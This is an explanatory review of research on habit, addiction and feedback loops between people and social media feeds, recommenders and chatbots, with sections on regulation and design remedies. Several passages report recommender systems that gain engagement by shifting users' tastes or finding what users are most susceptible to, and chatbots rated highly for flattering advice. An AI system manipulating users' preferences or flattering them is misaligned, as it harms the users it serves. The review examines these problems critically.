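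In the simpler of the paper's two versions, the stock then helps to determine use:

x = (v + ζS + γ − p) / k.

Here, v represents the person's own reasons for using the app, ζS is the pull of the stock, p is any price per hour, and k determines how quickly extra time loses value. Temptation, γ, is the extra value that use seems to have in the moment but did not have in advance. Someone with no temptation could still use an app for hours because they value it highly or because past use has made it more rewarding. Economists since Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy in 1988 have regarded such a habit as compatible with rational choice.

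### Paying people to use less

The experiment ran from March to July 2020 and covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The 1,933 people in the final analysis initially spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these apps. The researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over a three-week period, and announced the offer three weeks before that period began.

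| Three-week period | Effect of the offer on daily use |
|---|---|
| Announced, but not yet in force | −5 minutes |
| In force | −56 minutes |
| First period afterwards | −19 minutes |
| Second period afterwards | −12 minutes |

Both groups had the same apps throughout, so changes in the apps cannot explain why the paid group still used them less after the payments stopped. Using the apps less for three weeks must have reduced later demand. The cause may have been habit, which psychologists define as an automatic response to a cue, but Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that learning or neglected contacts could also explain the lasting drop. Someone who posts less for three weeks, for example, may return to fewer conversations.

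Participants seemed to understand the habit, since they accurately predicted that the effect would last, but they did little to prepare for it. Cutting down early would have made the payments easier to earn. Yet in the second half of the announcement period, their reduction in use was only 12% of what the model predicts for people who take full account of habit formation.

### Limits that people set themselves

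The researchers also gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. Most people who reached a limit either had to wait up to 20 minutes for more time or could not get any.

Participants received no reward for using the limit-setting tool, but 89% of those who had it set a limit that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the final three weeks. Access to the tool reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep it for three weeks.

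The surveys guided participants through setting limits and encouraged them to choose limits that matched their stated ideal. Fewer people might have used the tool without this help. Only 5% of the people surveyed at the start already used an app to limit their phone use. Participants with limits also spent about 12 more minutes a day on other phone apps, which offset roughly half of the reduction. The payments caused no detectable shift to other apps.

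Paying people to cut down raised an index of their wellbeing modestly, by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better. Neither the payments nor the limits clearly changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

### How 24 minutes became 48

The study's best-known estimate is that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 of the 153 minutes a day. Half of that estimate comes from the experiment, in which access to limits cut use by 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks. The researchers assumed that this was the full immediate effect of removing temptation, and they used their model to estimate the other 24 minutes.

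According to its estimates, a lasting cut of one minute a day eventually lowers the stock enough to reduce use by about another half-minute. That reduction lowers the stock further, and so on. A lasting cut of 24 minutes a day therefore grows to 24 + 12 + 6 + …, or about 48 minutes.

If this is correct, the effect of the limits should have grown during the experiment. The model's estimates imply a reduction of about 41 minutes a day by the final three weeks, but the measured effect had shrunk to 19 minutes by the last week. Allcott and colleagues note this discrepancy and suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits may respond differently to limits than to payments.

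The 16% reduction is therefore firmer evidence than the 31% estimate. The 16% figure could understate the problem, because many people extended their limits, and most of the paper's alternative assumptions produce estimates above 31%. But the further reduction expected as habits weaken did not appear in the only part of the experiment that could have shown it directly.

People also vary widely around the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, re-examined the results and estimated that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. In the original survey, 42% said they used their phones the right amount. Heavy use may simply be a choice for many people.

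### Posting for likes

Total screen time doesn't show why people come back. People who post may come back for the likes they receive. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested this in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, using a model developed to explain how quickly animals press a lever for food.

In the model, posting again soon takes more effort, but waiting delays the next batch of likes. Suppose the penalty for waiting t days is C/t + R × t, where C represents effort and R is the average rate of reward. The penalty is lowest when t = √(C/R). With C = 36 and R = 1, the best wait is six days. If R rises to 4, the best wait falls to three. Users in the model adjust their timing gradually as the likes come in, so they do not have to calculate the best wait.

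The researchers applied the full model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening. It explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning for about 70% of the Instagram users. Instagram users waited about 18% less time between posts, or roughly eight hours less, when their estimated reward rate was high. Forum users waited 8% to 18% less.

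Something else could have increased both likes and posting, such as a holiday that gave people good photographs to share. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes and received likes that appeared to come from other users. People waited about 11% longer between posts when each post received 0–9 likes than when it received 10–19. This shows that likes can affect how often people post, at least briefly.

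These users posted less often when likes became scarcer, which suggests that they were still responding to the reward, unlike the cinema-goers who kept eating stale popcorn out of habit. Lindström and colleagues say their data do not directly show whether heavy use is addictive. The data also cover only posting, so they provide little evidence about people who scroll for hours and never post.

### Feeling addicted and being addicted

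A person with a clinical addiction continues despite serious harm and struggles to stop, so frequent or automatic behaviour is not enough to qualify. Opening Instagram whenever the kettle is on may be a habit, but one that is easy to override and does little damage. It looks more like addiction when someone keeps scrolling through the night after repeated attempts to quit and is about to lose a job because of it. The DSM-5, the main American manual of mental disorders, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but does not include social media addiction.

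Many more Instagram users feel addicted than report serious symptoms. The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 US adults who used Instagram. According to Nautilus, a science magazine, 18% felt at least somewhat addicted, but only about 2% had scores that the study treated as a warning sign of possible addiction. In Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech*, Anderson says the true rate is probably lower, because a professional would be unlikely to diagnose everyone in the at-risk group. He argues that thinking of social media use as a habit helps people feel more in control.

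Other surveys produce much higher figures. *Physical activity and social media addiction* cites a review of 51 studies that put the rate among university students at 18.4%. Wiesboeck and Wang (2026) cite a World Health Organization report in which 11% of adolescents in Europe had problematic use. These studies covered younger people, but the figures also depend on the questions asked and the cut-off used. In the phone experiment, 41% of participants often or always had at least one experience that the researchers linked to severe addiction, such as losing sleep or trying and failing to cut down. Requiring several such experiences would have produced a smaller figure.

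In *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of addiction in people's behavior. Participants repeatedly chose whether to make an effort to earn time on TikTok. The researchers used these choices to estimate each person's general willingness to work for a reward, which they treated as a measure of wanting.

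In the first experiment, 95 young adults were about as willing to work for TikTok as for Netflix, though they liked TikTok less. The second experiment compared 122 people who said they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who did not. By analogy with drug addiction, those who felt addicted should have wanted TikTok more without necessarily liking it more. They did like it more, but there was no clear difference in how much the two groups wanted it.

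The researchers also made TikTok worse by removing its colour and sound. If users were responding to its value, they should all have become less willing to work for it, with addicted users slower to adjust. People enjoyed the altered version much less, but their willingness to work for it did not change overall, and the group who felt addicted were no slower to adjust than the others.

Gunschera and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the comparison with established addictions. The results do count against it, although the evidence that the two groups wanted TikTok equally was weak. They are less informative about habit. People using TikTok out of habit would be expected to keep working for a worse version of it, but the measure of wanting captures a general tendency to accept offers regardless of their costs and benefits, so it may be poor at detecting a drop in a reward's value.

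### Dependence on a useful chatbot

Habit and choice are harder to tell apart with chatbots, because people often use them to get work done. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week, and 74 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots.

These 74 people typically used a chatbot several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, and more often said that their use had increased a lot. Session length did not clearly differ between the two groups. The 74 were also more likely to strongly agree that they used chatbots to make life easier and improve their abilities. Yet on average they disagreed with statements from existing scales of AI dependence, such as that they could not bear to lose access. Only five used chatbots for companionship, so emotional attachment was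 probably not the main reason for their dependence.

Participants usually described dependence as turning to a chatbot first for almost everything and letting it think for them. One had relied completely on AI to pass a maths class. Another, a programmer, had noticed their coding skills fading as they spent more time reviewing code and less writing it.

Fading skills could increase demand for the chatbot even if the programmer feels no craving and doesn't use it automatically. If a task that once took the programmer three hours unaided now takes four, the chatbot saves an extra hour. In the economic model, this would look like habit formation, because past use has increased present demand. But the programmer might be making a sensible choice each day while becoming less able to work without the chatbot.

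The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Participants answered it only once, and people who find chatbots more useful may both use them more and feel more dependent on them. Several of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells a chatbot.

Usage records for cohorts, groups of people who joined in the same month, would show how use changes over time, but they could still mislead if they included only active users. Suppose 1,000 people start using ChatGPT in January, half sending two messages a day and half sending ten, for an average of six. If 250 of the light users leave by June and everyone else sends as many messages as before, the average among those who remain rises to 7.3. The average across all 1,000 original users, counting those who left as sending none, falls to 5.5.

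If the same people send more messages each month, the cause could be habit, a better chatbot or new skill in using it. If every cohort's use jumped when a better model came out, the most likely explanation would be that the chatbot had become more useful. If use rose with time since joining, regardless of the calendar date, it could be because people formed a habit, learned to use the chatbot better or lost some of their skill at working without it.

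The payment experiment on social media comes closer to separating habit from usefulness, because it randomly varied people's past use while both groups had the same apps. A similar trial could pay some chatbot users to stop for three weeks, then track their use and test how well they worked unaided. If their use stayed lower, recovered skills might explain part of the change if their unaided work had improved, but habit would be a more plausible explanation if their skills had not changed.

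### What regulators and juries mean by "addictive"

Institutions have begun to use the word "addictive" before psychiatrists have agreed on a diagnosis. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes addictive online design as design that aims to capture attention and maximise engagement. By that description, a feature can be addictive because of its purpose, even if few users develop a disorder. The Centre's report discusses problematic use as a possible result of such design.

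In February 2026, the European Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. One concern was that endless scrolling could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk Under the DSA*). That description fits habit better than clinical addiction. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". In July, the Commission demanded that Facebook and Instagram remove features it considered addictive (Euronews, 2026, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*).

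*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that the European Commission's proposals for a KIDS Act and a Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. ITIF also objects that no clinical evidence shows such design features cause addiction, and that the Commission confuses addiction with engagement.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages, according to Allcott and colleagues. The case was the first of thousands of pending lawsuits over social media addiction to reach trial. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) notes that TikTok settled beforehand.

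Scientific American's *Do you think these social media apps are addictive?* describes the verdict as holding the companies liable for apps that are addictive and harmful to young people. But a jury can find a company negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care, without deciding whether social media addiction is a medical disorder. A verdict in one case also cannot show how many users are affected.

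Allcott and colleagues suggest a narrower meaning of "addictive" that would answer part of ITIF's objection. They call a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would prefer, when choosing in advance, not to have it. Suppose people could decide on Sunday whether videos would play automatically for the rest of the week. Autoplay would be addictive in this sense if many people switched it off and those who still had it watched for longer, but merely engaging if people kept it because they enjoyed the extra videos.

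## Do people change how they present themselves?

The experiment with memes showed that likes can make people post sooner. Likes may also change what people say, and someone who says something often enough may come to see it as part of who they are. A change in how someone presents themselves is tactical if they make it to get a result, such as likes or a job. It is a habit if they speak the new way without thinking about it. It is a change in self-understanding if they would now honestly describe themselves differently.

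All three look alike while the system keeps responding in the same way. They should differ once the reward or the audience changes.

| Kind of change | After the reward or audience changes | In a private, honest self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Stops or reverses quickly | No change |
| Habitual | Continues in familiar settings, then fades | Little or no change |
| Self-understanding | Continues, including in new settings | Changes |

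### Likes and moral outrage

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) defined outrage as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They trained a program on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise outrage, then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The other half, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about an airline passenger whom staff had removed by force.

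When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The estimate controlled for the user's follower count, how much they tweeted, the feedback on their other tweets, and their outrage over the previous week. For someone who writes ten outraged tweets a day, that is one extra every three to five days.

Whether such small increases add up depends partly on how people respond when they get fewer likes than usual. In both groups, more likes than usual predicted more outrage the next day, but fewer likes than usual predicted less outrage only in the politically engaged group. If people respond to extra likes but not to missing ones, their outrage could keep rising. Brady and colleagues suggest that people notice likes more easily than missing likes. *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression* also points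 out that the major platforms give authors no count of negative reactions.

The escalation seems to have a limit, because recent likes had less effect on people who had been tweeting for longer. These users may have settled into a habit that getting more or fewer likes no longer changes, or they may have written that way from the start.

To test causation, the researchers ran two experiments with 120 people each on an imitation of Twitter. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from their new "network", then chose in each of 30 rounds whether to post an outraged tweet or a neutral one. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them more and more often. People whose network was mostly outraged initially favoured outrage by about five to one, while those with a neutral network leaned towards neutral tweets.

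In the second experiment, people with a neutral network got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose those over outraged ones. People can therefore learn restraint as well as outrage from likes, but on the real Twitter, outraged posts tend to get more likes.

The experiments are good evidence that likes can cause people to express more outrage. However, the researchers had told participants to learn their network's tastes and given them an incentive to collect likes, which encouraged them to choose tweets strategically. Participants also chose between tweets that other people had written, and the researchers did not measure whether they felt angrier. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* found that people reported feeling 0.19 standard deviations more outrage when they used Twitter than at other times. But they may have gone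 on Twitter because they were already angry, and the result does not show whether likes contributed.

### Seeing oneself in a feed

People who never post may still be affected if they treat their feed as a description of themselves. Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues interviewed 24 students in California who used TikTok for *The Algorithmic Crystal* (2022). One student said, "So the algorithm is just you," and most of them, especially the heavy users, believed the algorithm had learned who they were from what they watched.

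When the feed didn't match how participants saw themselves, they usually tried to correct it. One was sick of an Instagram page still full of Disney posts from a phase she had left behind. Another noticed that TikTok was showing her mostly white people and began liking more videos by Black creators. Such corrections can be hard to make. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that the most effective explicit way to get rid of unwanted content on TikTok was to mark a video "Not Interested", an option that is hard to find in the app.

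Sometimes the feed seemed to influence the participants instead. A few felt uncomfortable when it reflected interests they considered unhealthy, such as snack foods. One Mexican participant, who had found Spanish hard to learn, came across videos about "no sabo kids", a nickname for people like her who love the culture but don't speak the language. She already knew this about herself, but she learned from the videos that it had a name and that other people shared it.

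Other users have written posts and essays saying that TikTok revealed their sexuality to them. In *Coming Out through Algorithms*, Heggestad describes this trend and objects that these accounts emphasise the technology and neglect everything else that contributed.

A feed provides some evidence about its user, but less than it may seem to. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are gay, and that videos by gay creators fill the feeds of 60 of them and of 90 of the 900 straight users, who enjoy the jokes. Of the 150 people with such a feed, only 60 (40%) are gay. That is four times the rate among all users, but anyone who concluded from the feed that a user was gay would still be wrong 60% of the time.

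The feed's evidence about a user also comes largely from that user. In *Becoming Intimate with Algorithms*, Strecker (2026) reports that TikTok users felt their clicks and searches were like "sharing a secret with the algorithm". Someone who forgets those clicks and searches may count the same curiosity twice, because they take the resulting recommendations as independent evidence of their interests.

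Lee and colleagues interviewed each student only once, so they learned how people interpret a feed but could not measure whether anyone's view of themselves had changed. A person who says TikTok helped them understand themselves may be right, or they might have reached the same conclusion without it.

### Performing for an AI assessor

The clearest evidence that people tactically change how they present themselves comes from job and college applications. In 12 studies with 13,342 people, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025, *AI assessment changes human behavior*) found that people describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they think an AI will assess them.

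In one study, participants rated how analytically they approached tasks on a seven-point scale. They averaged 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. At least four days later, 1,138 of them answered again, many with a different assessor. Those who had both kinds of assessor averaged 6.00 for the AI and 5.52 for the human.

How much people changed their self-presentation did not clearly depend on whether the AI or the human assessed them first. If the AI assessment had altered how people saw themselves, those who faced the AI first should have changed their self-presentation less when they switched to a human. However, this was one short questionnaire, and years of applying for jobs through AI systems might have a different effect.

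Participants were responding to what they believed about AI, so the effect does not require an AI that actually rewards analytical answers. In another experiment, Goergen and colleagues asked some people to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. Everyone then ranked eight traits by how well each described them, with a place in a research pool at stake. Those who had done the writing task ranked analytical traits even lower than people who expected a human assessor did. The effect could become a feedback loop if employers hired people who gave analytical answers and then trained their systems on those hires, but the studies did not test this.

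The tactic could still change who gets a job. If an employer required a score of at least 6 on the analytical scale, 27% of participants would have passed with an AI assessor but not with a human one.

People may also keep using a tactic after it has served its purpose. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Across five studies, people changed how they played to teach an AI the behaviour they wanted from it. A summary of the paper, *Study Finds AI Training Causes Persistent Behavioral Changes in Human Decision-Making*, reports that people who had trained the AI kept playing the new way afterwards. The researchers concluded that the behaviour had become habitual. A habit would explain the persistence,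 but people might also have wanted to be consistent, or have decided that the new way of playing was right.

### Borrowed words

People seem to pick up a chatbot's vocabulary without any such purpose. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve". They have since extended the study to April 2026. They transcribed 824,634 episodes that a classifier had judged unscripted, because a speaker using notes might be reading out ChatGPT's text.

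The researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining data on how often they said other words. They chose words that ChatGPT does not favour and whose combined use had followed the same trend as "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Type of podcast | "Delve" compared with the estimate, 13–18 months after release | Last six months of data |
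|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all types | +9% | −35% |

The rise in the use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts is well supported, with an error range of 22% to 63%, while the 9% rise across all types of podcast could be chance. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar increase in talks at machine-learning conferences, though speakers often script those.

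People then used "delve" less as it became known as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's later models also use it less, so people probably saw it less often, but lower exposure should return a word to its old level, not push it below. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word, which would mean that people can drop a borrowed word once they notice it and care how it sounds. The less notorious words "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their expected levels.

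The podcast data cover more than nine years, but they track word use rather than individual speakers, so some of the change could come from different people making podcasts. Speakers may also have learned the words from AI-written articles or from one another without using a chatbot.

An experiment with 496 people tested whether they would pick up a chatbot's word choices. Participants played a picture-guessing game with the chatbot. The researchers had secretly told it to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

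Because the researchers randomly chose which synonym each person saw, the chatbot must have caused the difference. The change was probably not tactical, since almost nobody was aware of it. But three minutes is too short to establish a habit, and people routinely pick up words from human partners too. Saying "mug" also does not change how people see themselves.

### What people tell chatbots about themselves

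Talking to a chatbot about personal matters could affect self-understanding more directly. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) gives the example of someone who tells Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about an awkward conversation at work. If Claude replies that this was brave, the person may start to see the event, and perhaps themselves, in a way they would not have thought of alone.

People also seem to tell chatbots more as they get used to them. Akbulut and colleagues counted the pieces of personal information in participants' messages during their five-day trial of relationship advice. The average count rose by 0.16 per session with a chatbot that had no memory (about 0.6 by the fifth day) and by 0.25 with one that remembered earlier conversations (about 1.0).

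Participants' reports did not show this difference. Those who talked to a chatbot with a memory and those who talked to one without described their conversations as equally deep and intimate, and increasingly so with each session. People may therefore disclose more, without realising it, to a chatbot that remembers them. Such a chatbot can ask how the talk with your brother went, which invites a detailed answer even from someone no more willing to confide than before.

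The evidence for an effect of memory is suggestive at best. The average count over the whole trial was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The count rose faster with memory, and that difference was significant, but like the trial's other exploratory results it was not corrected for the number of comparisons. The trial also ended too soon to show whether people kept disclosing more.

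After the five days, participants also considered it more acceptable to share intimate information with AI, by 0.74 points on average. Memory made no clear difference. As with the rise in closeness, some of this shift may reflect people getting used to the study.

People sometimes invent details about themselves when they talk to companion chatbots. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes Character.AI users who play a "self-insert", a character based on their real identity with some fictional traits added. A count of personal disclosures in those chats would therefore include some fictional ones.

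Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, measured how people see themselves. Participants rated their own personality before and after one conversation with GPT-4o, which also completed a personality questionnaire. After conversations about personal topics, participants' ratings of themselves were closer to GPT-4o's ratings of itself, and to one another's. The shift was larger in longer conversations, but the study did not randomly assign conversation length, and participants who enjoyed the conversation may have both talked more and changed more.

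All participants talked to the same chatbot, so it is hard to tell whether they were taking on its traits. Talking about one's life to a polite listener might make anyone feel a little kinder and better organised, and a chatbot trained to be pleasant may also rate itself highly on those traits. Testing two chatbots with opposite personalities would separate these explanations. If users take on a chatbot's traits, the two groups should shift in opposite directions. Participants also answered the second questionnaire soon after the conversation, so the shift could have worn off by the next day.

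Another concern is that people who grow attached to a chatbot may become less sure of who they are. Fabes and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues in which people who were more attached to chatbots had a less clear and consistent sense of themselves (lower "self-concept clarity"). They also reported higher wellbeing. The survey measured everything at one time, so attachment may have made people less sure of who they are, or people who were already unsure may have been drawn to a companion that always responds.

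### Testing whether the changes last

Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) argue in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* that habits people form with chatbots spread into their dealings with other people. That would require the habits to last outside the chat. None of the studies described here followed people for months after the system's influence had ended, so it remains untested whether likes, feeds or chatbots lastingly change how people present themselves.

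Researchers could study why people express outrage by hiding the like counts on randomly chosen volunteers' own posts for three months. Outrage that people perform for likes should drop within days or weeks, as they realise they can no longer see which posts earn likes. Habitual outrage should fade more slowly. If outrage continued unchanged, likes had probably not been sustaining it, even if they had started it.

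Researchers could recruit people who have never used a chatbot for personal conversations, and randomly give them an outgoing chatbot, a reserved but equally likeable one, or none. After three months of daily use, everyone would lose access. Researchers would have participants describe themselves anonymously and record them talking to strangers. They would do both at the start, on the last day of access, and one week and six months later. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 400 people per group, plus extra for dropouts.

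People who still talked more like the outgoing chatbot a week after using it, but described themselves as they always had, would have picked up a habit. If their anonymous self-descriptions still differed from those of the other groups after six months, the chatbot would have changed how they understood themselves. Ratings from friends who did not know which chatbot each person had used would help show whether the new self-description was more accurate than the old one.

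## Can users, designers or regulators correct the loop?

If users drive the loop, better controls should let them fix a feed that has gone wrong. If systems change their users, controls will not be enough, because someone whose tastes have shifted sees nothing to correct, and developers must change what they train the system to achieve. If habit drives the loop, the better remedy is a limit that people set in advance, such as the phone time limits that cut use by 16% in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. Regulators have started to demand some of each of these remedies.

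### Buttons and resets

In 2022 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a test of YouTube's controls. More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to videos. The researchers randomly assigned which of YouTube's own signals the button sent for each person, and for a control group it sent none. They counted later recommendations that resembled a video the person had rejected.

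| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Even the most effective user control left more than half of the unwanted recommendations in place. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately do not block whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. The results apply to YouTube as it was in 2022, and the company may have changed the controls since.

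Newer findings about TikTok are mixed. Kaplan and colleagues found that the "Not Interested" button was the most effective explicit way to remove unwanted content but was hard to find. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that EU investigators found that the button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. Both findings can be true if later viewing gradually undoes the button's effect.

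A reset clears the system's record of a person. In the earlier example of a feed with two types of item, a reset after ten rounds would cut A's share from 98% to 50%. But the user still clicks on 60% of A items and 40% of B items, so ten rounds later A's share would be back at 98%. A reset helps someone whose interests have changed, but does little when the system exaggerates interests the person still has. It also deletes everything useful the system had learned.

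### When an instruction and later behaviour disagree

On 13 October 2026, Meta added controls to Facebook that accept requests in users' own words. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that people can add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt. A language model interprets the request, and Meta says recommendations can change within the same session. Trattner (2026) points out in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?* that "Keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos" is easier to type than to set in a menu.

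Meta also says it combines these instructions with existing signals, so a request does not necessarily determine what the person will see. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring, and the reader asks to see no more videos about the illness, but later opens a headline about a new treatment. It is then unclear whether the system should recommend the topic again.

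Suppose each finished video adds one point to a topic's score, and asking to see less subtracts five. Five finished videos would cancel the request, even if the user watched them only to check whether they were true. Such requests can also expire. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* states that Facebook's older "Show more" and "Show less" buttons change the scores of similar posts "temporarily".

A permanent block avoids this problem, but people change their minds and may forget that they set it. The three views also disagree about whether the user's request or the later click deserves more weight. If behaviour reveals what people want, the latest click is the better evidence. On the habit view, the user made the request on reflection but clicked on impulse. If the feed shapes its users' tastes, it may have partly caused the click.

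Trattner proposes that platforms let users state how long a request should last and how broadly it applies. A one-month pause would hold for a month whatever the person watched, while a milder "show less" could still adapt to their viewing. Platforms would also explain what they will recommend instead, and removing a topic from recommendations would not unfollow any accounts. This settles the conflict by letting users decide in advance whether their request or their viewing takes priority, but the system still has to recognise the topic. A block on dieting videos might miss a video called "what I eat in a day", or remove a cookery lesson.

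Controls also affect only the people who use them, and someone absorbed in videos about sadness may be especially unlikely to open a settings page.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Developers could use people's stated preferences by default for everyone, instead of relying on each user to find a setting. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They compared tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected for each user with those in a chronological feed, and asked users about both.

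The ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the ranking selected. When the researchers instead ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the selected tweets contained less anger, partisanship and hostility.

The selection based on users' stated preferences may also have contained more material that they already agreed with. If someone rejects both an insulting tweet from a political opponent and a polite one, ranking by stated preference removes both. A designer who wants to keep the polite tweet must add a rule that the user did not ask for. The researchers explored what a different ranking would select, so their results do not show how people would feel after using it for six months.

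Most users answer few surveys. A platform can predict the missing answers, but it will base many of those predictions on users' behaviour. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a model that estimates how likely someone is to click "Interested" if asked, based partly on what the person has previously reshared. If people reshare posts that make them angry, that engagement still partly shapes the prediction of what they would say they want.

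### Longer rewards and wider exploration

Companies could also measure engagement over a longer period. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, engagement rises as a feed becomes harder to put down, until users quit altogether. A company that looked only at session length would miss this loss, which it could detect by checking whether people were still using the feed a year later.

But a longer horizon also gives the system more time to gain from changing its users, as Carroll and colleagues' long-run recommender did. Counting return visits over a year still measures use, and people may return out of habit. Asking people after a year whether they are glad they used the service would be more informative, but the company would have to reach those who left as well as those who stayed.

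Exploration means showing some items that the system does not expect to score best. Suppose the feed of A and B items reserves a fifth of its places for an even mix and divides the rest according to clicks, as before. If A's share is s, its next share is

0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6s / (0.6s + 0.4(1 − s)).

A's share now settles at about 76% instead of approaching 100%. The user clicks on about 55 of every 100 items, compared with 60 in a feed made up entirely of A.

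In this example the user's tastes are fixed. When tastes change, exploration can backfire. In work by Jiang and colleagues, a little noise helped one recommender find items that were more prone to runaway interest. They still recommended continuous random exploration, together with a catalogue that keeps growing, as the best protection against narrowing. The amount of exploration matters, because a system that explores a little and then exploits whatever it finds is searching for the items to which a user is most susceptible.

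### A penalty for changing the user

Carroll and colleagues tried to remove a recommender's incentive to change users' tastes by training it to seek engagement while penalising the shifts it caused. In their simulation, the penalised system avoided the harmful shifts and still produced engagement. To apply such a penalty, a designer has to specify what to compare the user's tastes with.

The earlier example of cookery and celebrity gossip shows how much depends on this choice. Cookery videos always get a 60% click rate, while gossip starts at 50% and gains five percentage points each time it appears. Over ten rounds, the system's score is now

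clicks − 0.03 × distance between the final gossip rate and the baseline, in percentage points.

One possible baseline is the user's starting rate of 50%. Another is the 75% rate they would reach with a random feed that is half gossip.

| What the system shows | Clicks | Score, baseline of 50% | Score, baseline of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cookery | 6.00 | 6.00 | 5.25 |
| Half and half | 6.00 | 5.25 | 6.00 |
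| All gossip | 7.25 | 5.75 | 6.50 |

The best policy is to show only cookery under the first baseline and only gossip under the second, even though the user, the videos and the size of the penalty are the same in both cases.

People's tastes would change even without a recommender, and a penalty on all change would penalise a system for helping someone discover opera. Carroll and colleagues therefore wanted to penalise only departures from "natural" change, which they estimated using random recommendations. But a random feed reflects whatever the catalogue contains. If nine in ten new videos were gossip, a random feed would make people fonder of gossip, and that change would count as natural.

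Other baselines also have problems. Nobody can observe what a person would have liked if the platform had never existed. A designer could ask users whether they approve of how their tastes have changed, but a system that can alter tastes may also be able to alter approval. A user's tastes on joining could serve as the baseline, but a designer might not want to protect them if the user was already preoccupied with extreme dieting. Better data would help to predict how each kind of feed changes people's tastes, but choosing which of the results counts as normal is a judgement about what is good for people.

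### Slower ratings for chatbots

Users can rate a chatbot's reply before they know how its advice turns out. Someone told that they were right to stop speaking to their brother can enjoy the support that evening, but doesn't yet know how the next six months without him will go. Novelty also inflates early ratings. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm chatbots lost most of their lead in engagingness over twenty sessions.

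Developers could ask users to rate a conversation again after a week or a month. They would get fewer answers, mostly from people who still used the chatbot, and other events would affect the ratings. The delay would slow development. Later ratings would still measure approval, so a chatbot that had convinced someone to cut off contact with their brother might receive a good one.

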